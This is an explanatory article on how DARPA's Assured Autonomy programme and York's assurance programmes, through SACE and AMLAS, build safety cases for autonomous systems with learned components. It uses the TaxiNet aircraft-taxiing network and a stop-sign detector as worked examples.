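# How research programmes assure autonomous systems that use machine learning

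## What the programmes set out to assure, and the example used here

In engineering, assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property such as safety. This confidence is hard to establish for autonomous systems, which pursue goals with little or no supervision from a human operator, largely because so many of them contain learning-enabled components. These are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules, typically a neural network such as one that locates a runway in a camera image. Two research programmes, both announced in 2017, studied how to justify confidence in such systems. DARPA, the advanced research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran Assured Autonomy. The other was the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York in England, where its work continues at the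 Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

Both programmes work towards an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The argument has a top-level claim, for instance that an unmanned aircraft will stay on the runway while it taxis in daylight. Engineers split that claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a sceptic can inspect, such as a test record or a proof. "In daylight" is part of the operating context, which covers the places and conditions in which the system has to work, its tasks, and the other users around it. Context matters because evidence from one context may be worthless in another.

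### Why ordinary safety engineering does not fit

Sandeep Neema, who managed the DARPA programme, illustrated the difficulty by comparing two brake-by-wire systems in *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective contractors. In the manual system, a driver operates the brakes through electronics. In the automated system, which is designed to avoid collisions, a camera feeds a trained neural network, and the controller learns the car's dynamics. According to Neema, engineers can assure the safety of the manual system but not that of the automated one.

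The manual system has a specification, written before the system was built, that states how much braking a given pedal pressure should produce and how quickly. Programmers wrote code to meet each requirement, reviewers traced the code back to the requirements, and testers worked through the range of pedal pressures, which is a single variable with a minimum and a maximum. After leaving the factory, the brakes continue to behave as they did in the tests.

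This sequence breaks down near the start for a trained network. The designers choose a goal and supply examples, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs roughly match the examples. Nobody can trace one of those numbers back to a requirement. The requirement is also hard to write. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a network that must recognise any image of a car five metres ahead. Those images vary with the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and no one has a mathematical description of the full set, so testers cannot work through it.

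Neema preferred to state explicit safety and functional goals and collect evidence for each, whereas traditional standards put more weight on whether the developers followed a prescribed process. Another approach is to run the machine, without relying on specifications, until its accident record is demonstrably no worse than a human operator's. DARPA (2017), announcing the programme on 16 August, judged this prohibitive as the sole method because it could take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and simulation gives very little confidence about rare and catastrophic events.

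On the programme's home page, *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA also criticises existing methods for assuming that a system stops learning once it is in service. This criticism applies to fewer systems than one might expect, because developers often train a network in advance and then freeze it. A frozen network still has to work in a changing world, with fresh paint on the runway or a low winter sun. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between a component's training data and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift and the missing specification are the bigger worries for frozen networks.

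### Reliable systems can be unsafe

A reliable system consistently performs its specified function under stated conditions, while a safe system does not expose anyone to an unacceptable risk of harm. People often confuse the two. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) separates them for an aircraft that taxis by itself. The functional objective is to stay close to the runway centreline and point along it, and the safety objective is to avoid running off the side. An aircraft that weaves three metres either way performs its function badly but, on a wide runway, harms nobody. An aircraft that follows the centreline to the centimetre is reliable, but it will hit a fuel truck standing on the line.

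Conversely, an aircraft can be right to stop even though it then fails to taxi. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a live test in which an aircraft correctly stopped when its camera feed became noisy or obscured, and waited until it could safely continue.

Safety engineers work backwards from hazards to their causes. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm in some circumstances, such as an aircraft well off the centreline and still turning away. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* gives two of the many possible causes: a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft off the line, and centreline markings that the camera cannot see. In its example, the aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk in poor visibility, conditions that could plausibly hide the markings. This second cause can occur even if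 every part of the aircraft is working as intended, for instance when water covers the paint.

This sort of trouble is common with learned components. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system whose network estimates an aircraft's position from camera images. They collected simulated runs in which the aircraft strayed too far from the centreline, then reran them with the true position in place of the network's estimate. The aircraft met its requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network's wrong estimates. Nothing had broken, since the network computed what its training had made it compute.

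### DARPA's Assured Autonomy

DARPA's stated aim was continual assurance, which is given provisionally at design time, then monitored and updated as the system and its environment change. This relies on what Neema's briefing calls conditional evidence, which holds only while stated assumptions hold. Suppose engineers prove that a network steers a taxiing aircraft correctly for every image typical of a dry runway at midday. The proof is still valid at dusk, but it no longer applies to the aircraft. A monitor therefore has to check the light and the runway surface while the aircraft moves, and the claim that the network steers correctly has to be withdrawn when conditions no longer match the assumptions.

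Neema divided the programme into four technical areas, and the division follows from this idea.

- **Design for assurance** covered tools for use before deployment. They included formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely written property for every input in a stated set, and simulators that provoke unexpected behaviour. Teams were also to find ways of generating monitors automatically from the design.
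- **Assurance monitoring and control** covered those monitors in the running system, where they enforce hard safety limits and detect distribution shift. Learning algorithms that respect safety limits came under the same heading.
- **Dynamic assurance** meant assurance cases in a form that software can re-evaluate during operation, as the monitors report.
- **Integration and experimentation** supplied the vehicles, simulators and test problems.

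A company that won a contract to supply a test platform could not also win work in the other three areas, so different people set the problems and solved them. The plan ran for 48 months, from 2018 to 2022, in three phases, with numerical targets that tightened at each phase.

Three teams stood out in DARPA's account of the first phase. Boeing worked on aircraft taxiing with Collins Aerospace, SGT and the University of California, Berkeley, which contributed VerifAI, the toolkit that Fremont and colleagues used on TaxiNet. HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. HRL combined computer-checked safety proofs with a monitor that measures how far the real vehicle departs from the mathematical model behind the proofs. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an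 underwater vehicle that had to inspect equipment on the seafloor without a map.

DARPA counted all three as successes, and the aircraft did detect an obstacle during a live taxi and steer around it. But these demonstrations covered only a handful of chosen problems, and the results were reported by DARPA, which sponsored the work. Neema said at the time that important work remained before any of the technology would be eligible for real-world deployment. DARPA has since moved on to a programme called ANSR, selecting teams to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning in the hope that such systems will be easier to trust (DARPA, 2023).

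### York's programme and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy

The York programme began as a response to a 2016 review of robotics and autonomous systems by Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering research and the safety of infrastructure. The review identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to gaining the benefits of these systems. The university announced the programme in November 2017, with John McDermid, a specialist in software safety, in charge (University of York, 2017). The Foundation would contribute £10 million and the university £2 million over an initial five years from January 2018. The announcement also said that some of the organisations developing the technology were unfamiliar with established safety engineering.

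Slides from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP, 2018) show that York intended other organisations to do significant parts of the work. The slides also contrast the new safety problems with the field's traditional focus on failure, a contrast illustrated by the wet runway with invisible markings. By the time the programme ended in 2023, it had funded 26 demonstrator projects around the world, published 169 peer-reviewed papers and trained more than 1,000 people, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*.

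The Centre for Assuring Autonomy took over in April 2024. University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024) lists its research priorities as assurance after deployment, human-centric autonomy and informed governance. York describes the first programme as worth £12 million and the Centre as a £10 million partnership, while Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, which covers both periods. These figures probably overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

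DARPA mainly wanted publicly available software tools that engineers could build into their existing design processes. York mainly produces written guidance, free to developers, regulators and researchers. Its best-known guidance is AMLAS, a method for assuring a machine-learned component, and SACE. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* presents SACE as a detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system. DARPA's teams also published papers, and York researchers have run verification tools on TaxiNet with colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing.

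The two programmes also try to justify slightly different claims. DARPA's teams wanted to show that a particular machine meets stated safety and functional goals, and keeps meeting them as conditions change. McDermid described York's purpose as realising the benefits of autonomous systems "without unacceptable risk". That claim is broader because someone has to decide which risks are acceptable, and they can't do so by proving theorems about a neural network.

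Neither DARPA nor York's Centre can certify an autonomous system. Certification is a formal ruling, by an authority with the legal power to give it, that a product meets the rules for its use. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration certify civil aircraft, and armed forces have their own airworthiness authorities. DARPA funds research and passes on the results. York describes its Centre as neutral and independent, and the Centre works with regulators but has no power to license anything. Using every DARPA tool and following all of York's guidance would give a developer good material for an application, but the regulator could still reject it.

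### TaxiNet and its steering law

TaxiNet is a convenient test case because its task is narrow. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing, a neural network estimates the crosstrack error $p$, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, and the heading error $\theta$, which is its angle to that line. A short hand-written formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft's movement then changes what the camera captures in the next image, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop.

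Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use the version of the formula that most later mathematical work has adopted. The steering angle $\phi$ is

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

and the aircraft responds according to

$$\dot p = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi$$

where $v$ is the taxiing speed, 5 metres per second, and $L$ is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. The dots mean rates of change. The minus signs turn the aircraft back towards the line.

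The formula is given without units. Katz and colleagues let $p$ range from -11 to 11 metres and $\theta$ from -30 to 30 degrees, and *SAVER* (2024), a paper on a sampling-based verification toolbox, applies the same law starting from 5 metres and 10 degrees, so the steering angle must also be in degrees. If it were in radians, an offset of 2 metres would call for a steering angle of about 85 degrees, which would turn the wheel almost sideways. The equation for $\dot\theta$, however, gives radians per second, so anyone who reproduces the calculation has to convert the heading to degrees before using it in the steering law.

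If an aircraft is 2 metres off the line and parallel to it, and the network estimates both numbers perfectly, the steering angle is $-0.74 \times 2 - 0.44 \times 0 = -1.48$ degrees. Since $v/L$ is 1 per second, the aircraft turns at $\tan(-1.48°)$, or -0.0258 radians per second, which is again about -1.48 degrees per second. Cai and colleagues update the aircraft's motion every twentieth of a second but have the controller issue only one command a second. After one second the heading error is therefore -1.48 degrees. The aircraft has rolled 5 metres forward and only about 6 centimetres towards the line, so $p$ is now 1.94 metres.

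The controller computes $-0.74 \times 1.94 - 0.44 \times (-1.48)$, or about -0.78 degrees, from the next image. The heading term is already reducing the turn, which keeps the aircraft from crossing the line sharply.

Suppose instead that the network's first estimate had the wrong sign, placing the aircraft 2 metres off on the other side of the line. The steering angle would be +1.48 degrees, and a second later the aircraft would be 2.06 metres out and pointing away from the line. An accurate estimate at that point would give a command of about -2.2 degrees and start to bring the aircraft back, so a single wrong estimate has little effect. But a long run of errors in the same direction can take the aircraft off the runway. The network's average accuracy on separate images doesn't show whether its errors are isolated or come in long runs, so much of the research on TaxiNet studies the closed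 loop.

### Different networks under one name

Researchers have used several different networks as TaxiNet, and results for one do not carry over to another. Boeing's is a large convolutional network, a type that scans an image for visual patterns. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed a version with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes another large taxiing network, from industrial partners, that takes images of the same size but has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

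The small version comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) at Stanford, who wanted a network that verification software could handle quickly. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, they cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to grey, divided it into 128 square boxes and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each. They then shifted the overall brightness to a fixed level. The result is an image of 8 by 16 pixels in which the runway markings appear as pale smudges. Their network has 32 simple on-off units, known as ReLUs. Their control formula, $0.015\,p + 0.008\,\theta$, produces a rudder command, so its coefficients are not interchangeable with those of the later steering law.

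Most of the formal proofs concern this small network or close variants of it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) states that the shrunken images are a simplification to make verification feasible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the system as a benchmark, but the inputs are now the aircraft's position and two extra variables, from which a second network generates the image. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a different network, which reads colour images of 240 by 320 pixels and sorts the aircraft's position into a few coarse bins.

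A proof about a function of 128 grey values implies nothing about a different function of 216,000 colour values, even when both steer the same simulated aircraft. The studies also set different limits on distance from the centreline. Boeing's main requirement in the study by Fremont and colleagues was to stay within 1.5 metres. Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed 8 metres, with a separate limit of 35 degrees on heading error, and Katz and colleagues put the runway's edge at 10 metres. An aircraft 6 metres off the centreline and parallel to it would fail the first standard and pass the other two.

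## Defining safe operation for the whole system

A taxiing aircraft may need to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline or within 8, depending on the aircraft, the runway and the conditions. Engineers have to specify all three before they can set requirements for a neural network. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's method for doing so. This is the current version, 1.1, and its main changes concern verification.

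The top claim of the resulting safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument has two branches, which cover operation inside and outside a defined operating context. Developers work through eight stages alongside their ordinary safety process and return to earlier stages when later ones reveal new hazards. Each stage produces documents, known as artefacts, that support a particular claim.

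| Stage | What goes in | Main artefacts | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | System concept | Autonomous capabilities, operational domain model, operating scenarios, validation reports | The context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Domain model, operating scenarios | Decision analysis, hazardous scenarios, validation report | The list of hazardous scenarios is complete |
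| 3. Safe operating concept | Operating context, hazardous scenarios, definition of "sufficiently safe" | Safe operating concept, justification report | Meeting the concept sufficiently reduces the risk of every listed scenario |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above, proposed design | Requirements for this level, justification report | The new requirements preserve the intent of those above |
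| 5. Design | Requirements for this level, design process | Design, log of decisions, justification, review | The design can meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Design, domain model | Safety analysis, design changes or extra requirements | Developers have acceptably managed the failures that the design could introduce |
| 7. Operation out of context | Domain model, conditions outside it, model of transitions, risks stakeholders accept | Boundary and transition assessments, minimum risk strategy, verification report | The system stays sufficiently safe outside its context |
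| 8. Verification | Operating context, safe operating concept, requirements | Verification strategy, plan, log and results | The system satisfies each safety requirement |

### Writing the operating context

The operating context has three parts: what the system does without human control, the conditions in which it does so (the operational domain model), and the sequences of events it will meet. For an aircraft like the one in the TaxiNet studies, a first draft might read:

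- The software steers and brakes the aircraft along the runway. A remote operator starts each run after clearance from the control tower.
- The runway is dry, paved and 20 metres wide, with a painted centreline. A second runway crosses it.
- The aircraft taxis between 6 am and 6 pm, under any cloud but not in rain, with a crosswind below 10 knots.
- Its speed never exceeds 5 metres per second, or about 10 knots.
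- Other aircraft may land on the runway, and service vehicles may cross it.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) covers a wider range of conditions for autonomous taxiing, including night, rain and low visibility. If these are excluded, the developer needs less evidence, but the aircraft cannot taxi autonomously in them.

The right level of detail is difficult to choose. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain model includes "walls". Some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall, so the model also has to state what the walls are made of. "Between 6 am and 6 pm" has a similar weakness, because Fremont and colleagues found in simulation that early-morning light and the aircraft's own shadow both made TaxiNet perform worse. The draft should therefore specify the sun's height and direction. But each added detail multiplies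 the number of combinations. Dividing the day into 24 half-hours, the sky into six types of cloud and a 2-kilometre runway into 100-metre stretches gives 2,880 combinations, not including variations in wind or worn paint.

### Finding hazardous scenarios

A system's hazards also depend on its context. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. They consider working scenario by scenario the only realistic way to identify hazards in complex surroundings.

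In SACE, a hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. To find these combinations, engineers break each operating scenario into steps and mark the points at which the software has to choose an action. For each choice they tabulate the true situation, the situation as the software represents it, the available options and the outcome. This analysis could give the following list for taxiing:

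- The aircraft reaches the crossing runway, where the centreline and edge markings are interrupted, and steers to one side.
- The sun is low and shines into the camera, and the aircraft steers away from the centreline.
- The aircraft's shadow lies across the markings, and the aircraft turns towards the runway's edge.
- A service vehicle is standing on the centreline, and the aircraft keeps its speed and direction.
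- The aircraft approaches the end of the runway and does not slow down.
- The runway ahead is clear, another aircraft is about to land, and the taxiing aircraft stops.

None of these entries mentions the neural network. Hawkins and colleagues leave the software's incorrect estimates out of the definition because they are just possible causes of unsafe operation. For example, an aircraft can leave the runway because of a wrong position estimate or a jammed nosewheel. The list also remains valid if the designers replace the camera.

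An unnecessary stop can be hazardous, but this is easy to overlook because stopping seems safe. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that wrongly detects a cyclist on a roundabout and stops, so the car behind runs into it. That collision would probably be less severe than hitting a cyclist, but it is still a hazard. An aircraft that stops needlessly on a runway in use creates a similar hazard.

### Two requirements that pull against each other

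The safe operating concept contains system-level requirements that reduce the risk of these scenarios. They describe behaviour that an observer could see from outside, so they apply to the aircraft and not to its network. Boeing's requirement that TaxiNet always keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline is already close to this form. A testable version is that, while the aircraft taxis automatically within its operating context,

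$$|p(t)| \le 1.5\ \text{metres at every time } t,$$

where $p$ is the true crosstrack error, measured independently of the camera. The absolute value makes the limit apply on both sides of the line. The word "true" matters because a network that put the aircraft 1 metre from the line when it was really 4 metres away would otherwise pass. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* likewise applies its limit, 2 metres for a particular aircraft and application, to the actual offset.

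Fremont and colleagues started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the line and allowed it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres. It then had to stay within that distance until the 30-second simulation ended. With this rule, a tester can mark every run as a pass or a fail, including those that begin away from the line.

An aircraft that exceeds the limit is still on the runway. At 5 metres per second and a constant heading error of 10 degrees, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second and takes roughly 10 seconds to move from 1.5 metres from the centreline to the runway edge at 10 metres. At 25 knots, this takes less than 4 seconds. The wheels on that side would reach the edge sooner, because $p$ refers to the aircraft's central axis.

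A second requirement is that the aircraft shall not stop on the runway unless something blocks its path, it cannot locate the centreline, or the tower or operator tells it to. This can conflict with the first requirement, because stopping at the slightest doubt helps the aircraft avoid leaving the runway.

If the markings disappear from view in 10 of 1,000 runs, a sensitive detector might stop the aircraft in all 10 and also in 99 of the other 990. A less sensitive one might stop it in 9 of the 10 and in 20 of the other 990. Choosing the sensitive detector would then prevent one dangerous run and cause 79 more needless stops. That makes it the better choice on an empty airfield, but it may be the worse one if aircraft are landing every few minutes.

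Engineers can ease the conflict with a reduced operating domain, which is a set of tighter limits that apply when something has gone wrong. If the markings fade, the aircraft could slow to 1 metre per second and continue. It would then take about 50 seconds to drift to the edge instead of 10, and it would not block the runway by stopping.

### Deciding how safe is safe enough

Someone also has to define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition outside SACE because it depends on law, ethics and the risks that people will tolerate. McDermid and colleagues describe a separate York process that informs the definition by considering benefits, harms, human autonomy and fairness.

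One option is to set an absolute target, such as no more than one runway excursion in a million runs. This gives testers a clear number, but somebody has to justify it, and showing that an event is so rare takes a great deal of testing.

Another approach is to compare the machine with a human operator, but choosing the human standard is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues report that the UK Law Commission consulted the public on whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority.

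Averages can also hide where the risk falls. Suppose pilots leave a runway once in 100,000 runs, equally often at each of 20 stretches, while an automated system leaves it once in 200,000 runs but always at the same intersection. The system halves the overall risk, but people working beside that intersection face ten times the risk they did before. Judging performance in each scenario, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as an alternative, would reveal this increase.

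The third option, common in British safety practice, is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Developers keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. If a second type of sensor were cheap and effective, they would have to fit it even if the aircraft already outperformed human pilots. The engineers who accept a risk are often not the people exposed to it, and Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, treat both this criterion and the transfer of risk from one group to another as ethical matters.

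These criteria can be combined. For taxiing, it seems better to set a fixed limit on the risk from each hazardous scenario, and reduce that risk further wherever practicable, than to rely on a single average, because TaxiNet's failures cluster in particular places and lighting conditions.

### From the aircraft to its parts

In stages 4 to 6, engineers break the requirements down through the design, one level at a time. In stage 4, they divide the 1.5-metre limit among the parts, for instance by setting a maximum error for the position estimate and a maximum delay for the steering. They then use York's companion method, AMLAS, for the learned component.

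Stage 5 covers the design, including backup parts. A second camera of the same type, facing the same way, gives little protection against low sun because the glare affects both. A satellite positioning receiver is not affected by glare.

In stage 6, engineers look for failures that the chosen design could introduce, using prompts such as "less" (the system detects fewer objects than are present) and "erroneous but credible". The second prompt suits TaxiNet well because a simple range check would accept an estimate of 2 metres to the left when the aircraft is 2 metres to the right.

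Verification in stage 8 can use testing, mathematical proof or both. Testing can use the real aircraft but covers only a sample of the situations it could meet. A proof covers every case in a model, but the model may differ from the aircraft. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise using formal methods, such as proof, with caution and alongside testing.

### When the aircraft leaves its operating context

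Conditions may move outside the system's operating context during a task, for example if rain begins when the aircraft is halfway down the runway. Stage 7 requires evidence that the system recognises when it is leaving its context, has a strategy for minimising risk while outside it, and leaves and re-enters it safely.

Software can easily recognise some boundaries, such as a limit on the sun's height, which it can calculate from the time and the aircraft's position. But the aircraft may have no sensor for other conditions, such as wet paint, so developers can use a substitute measurement. One SACE example uses a car's automatic-wiper sensor to enforce a limit on rainfall, which is acceptable because the wipers switch to their rapid setting before the rain reaches the limit. Developers can also add a margin. For example, a drone cleared for winds below 15 km/h and gusts up to 20 km/h might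 use a single limit of 12 km/h. The software may also need to treat the aircraft as outside its operating context for a minimum period, so that automatic control doesn't switch on and off repeatedly during passing showers.

When the system leaves its operating context, it can try to return to it, hand over to a person or stop. Handing over is slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite about 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car after taking control. If a remote operator took that long, the drifting aircraft in the earlier calculation would leave the runway well before the operator had it under control. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that seldom requires intervention, and they lose skill without practice. The aircraft should therefore brake before it calls the operator. Since a stationary aircraft is also a hazard, the strategy needs an immediate warning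 to the tower and a way to clear the runway.

### What designers specify and what people intend

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour designers specify. They attribute this gap to unpredictable surroundings, the system's complexity, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

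Boeing's requirement that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline shows how easily this gap appears. DARPA's programme wanted the aircraft to steer around a truck on the centreline, but to do that it has to move farther than the requirement allows. A pilot understands this exception without being told, but engineers have to write it down, then decide how far the aircraft may move and what it should do if a fire engine is coming the other way.

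Burton and colleagues argue that designers who use machine learning do not have to specify every rule, but must still show that the learned behaviour matches what they intended. They discuss AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Its designers translated "cure the patient" into choosing actions likely to move the patient to a better-scoring state, out of 750 states based on electronic records. The records miss some fluid losses, and the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor could see already had too much.

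Developers can narrow the gap by restricting the operating context, which makes the system less useful; by limiting what the learned component does, which can require expensive extra components; or by keeping a person in charge, which fails if that person trusts the machine too readily. Burton and colleagues expect designers to keep amending specifications after deployment. SACE covers only work done before deployment, so the operator needs another process for those amendments.

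### Finding what the hazard list has missed

The argument in stage 3 covers only listed scenarios, so if the team leaves the aircraft's shadow off the hazard list, nobody writes a requirement about shadows. The people collecting training images then have no particular reason to include sunny afternoons, and the testers have no reason to try them. The top claim could be false even if every document was accurate and every test passed.

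In stage 2, the team claims to have identified all hazardous scenarios, but Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street. A reviewer so can't fully confirm the claim, but can judge how thoroughly the team searched for hazardous scenarios.

A reviewer can start by checking that the analysis includes every condition, road user and decision in the operating context. If the context allows crosswinds but no scenario mentions them, the team needs to explain the omission. The reviewer can also check that the analysis covers false alarms as well as missed detections, because an analysis of missed detections alone will omit needless stops. It should also cover encounters unrelated to the task, such as a person wandering onto the runway. Once the aircraft is operating, any recorded event that matches none of the scenarios shows that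 the analysis is incomplete.

Independent testers can find hazards that the designers did not consider. Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues TaxiNet without describing its training images, so the testers did not know in advance which conditions the data lacked. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and found the shadow problem. Their simulations did not vary other traffic, so they could not have found the danger of stopping in front of a landing aircraft.

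## Setting requirements for the learned component and assuring its training

A requirement that an aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline does not specify how accurate its neural network must be, in which conditions, or what images are needed to train it. York's method for settling these questions is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give a later account in the journal paper *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, using a car's stop-sign detector as a worked example.

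AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as runway images labelled with the aircraft's true position. Its six stages start from the system's safety requirements, which can come from SACE. Developers go back to earlier stages when later ones reveal a problem. Each stage has a template for the matching part of the safety case.

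| Stage | What developers must produce | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on descriptions of the system and its environment | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, validated by expert review or simulation | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's, and the model meets them |
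| 3. Data | Data requirements with a justification, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results | The team developed the model appropriately, and it passes the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Results of tests or proofs, a justification of the verification data | The model meets each safety requirement on inputs that played no part in its development |
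| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, an integration test plan and results | The installed component still meets its safety requirements, and the operator can manage violated assumptions |

### From the system to the component

The stop-sign detector draws a box around each sign in a camera frame and labels it. To decide how often it may fail, Paterson and colleagues start with the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps judged against a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many stop signs a car passes in that distance, how many frames the software needs to recognise one, and how far away the car must start braking. This leads to three requirements:

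- The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a non-existent stop sign on the route is below 1% in each frame.
- It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second requirement limits needless stops, and the third prevents a car on a motorway from stopping for a sign that applies only to the exit.

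Testers should apply the first requirement's 95% figure to each sign separately. If they pool the frames from all signs, a detector that always misses one sign in 20 could still score 95%. The 1% limit looks generous. At 30 frames a second, it would allow a false detection about every three seconds on average, which is tolerable only if the decision software combines several frames. Even combining frames gives little protection against an advertisement that triggers a false detection in every frame.

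For TaxiNet, engineers can calculate part of the allowance from the steering law. Suppose the network's crosstrack estimate is always too high by $b$ metres and its heading estimate by $c$ degrees. The steering command is then

$$\phi = -0.74\,(p+b) - 0.44\,(\theta+c).$$

The aircraft settles when it stops moving sideways and stops turning, which means that $\theta$ and $\phi$ are both zero. Substituting these values gives $0.74\,(p+b) + 0.44\,c = 0$, or

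$$p = -b - 0.595\,c.$$

In the worst case, both biases push the aircraft the same way. Staying within 1.5 metres therefore requires

$$|b| + 0.595\,|c| \le 1.5.$$

A crosstrack bias of 0.3 metres and a heading bias of 2 degrees together use up 1.49 metres of the 1.5-metre limit, which leaves one centimetre for everything else. Most of the 1.49 metres comes from the heading bias, which adds about 60 centimetres per degree. A heading bias slightly above 2.5 degrees therefore exceeds the limit even if the crosstrack estimate is perfect.

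This calculation combines Boeing's limit with the steering law that Katz and colleagues used for the research version, so it illustrates the method and is not a requirement for Boeing's aircraft. It also ignores errors that change over time and the aircraft's movement before it settles. Even with perfect estimates and continuous steering, an aircraft that starts on the line with a 10-degree heading error swings out about 1.4 metres before returning. A usable requirement would have to allow for this swing.

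AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so scoping commonly fails because of a gap in the earlier hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues mention one such gap, found after a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer came into use. The system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed.

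### Why average accuracy is a poor safety requirement

In stage 2, developers turn the component's requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. At a minimum, AMLAS calls for performance requirements, which set thresholds for measures such as the rate of missed signs, and robustness requirements, which define the range of conditions in which the model must keep performing.

The stop-sign detector's performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The robustness requirement is to maintain that score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some cannot occur. These figures are illustrative targets, and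 Paterson and colleagues do not report a detector that met them.

One weakness of the example is that a single score replaces three requirements, so a detector could make up for missed signs with well-placed boxes. In the method's 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues caution that relying too much on one measure is likely to produce systems that pass their tests and still behave in unintended ways. Paterson and colleagues propose to justify the threshold by showing that a box overlap too poor for the score would also break the 1.2-metre limit. But the safety case has to show the reverse, that a detector that passes the score also keeps within 1.2 metres.

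Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph. An average can also hide mistakes concentrated in one place, as with the risk of leaving the runway. Suppose a taxiing network's crosstrack estimate is wrong by 0.1 metres along most of a 2,000-metre runway, but by 3 metres, always in the same direction, along the 100 metres around an intersection. Its average error is only about 0.25 metres, but the aircraft spends 20 seconds in those 100 metres, long enough to drift nearly 3 metres off the centreline.

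*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reports a similar pattern in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built in a driving simulator. In internal tests on 139,526 images, SMIRK's network found 99.9% of all pedestrians but only 78% of those who were partly hidden. Partly hidden pedestrians appeared in 778 images, or 0.6% of the total, but accounted for 169 of the network's 191 misses.

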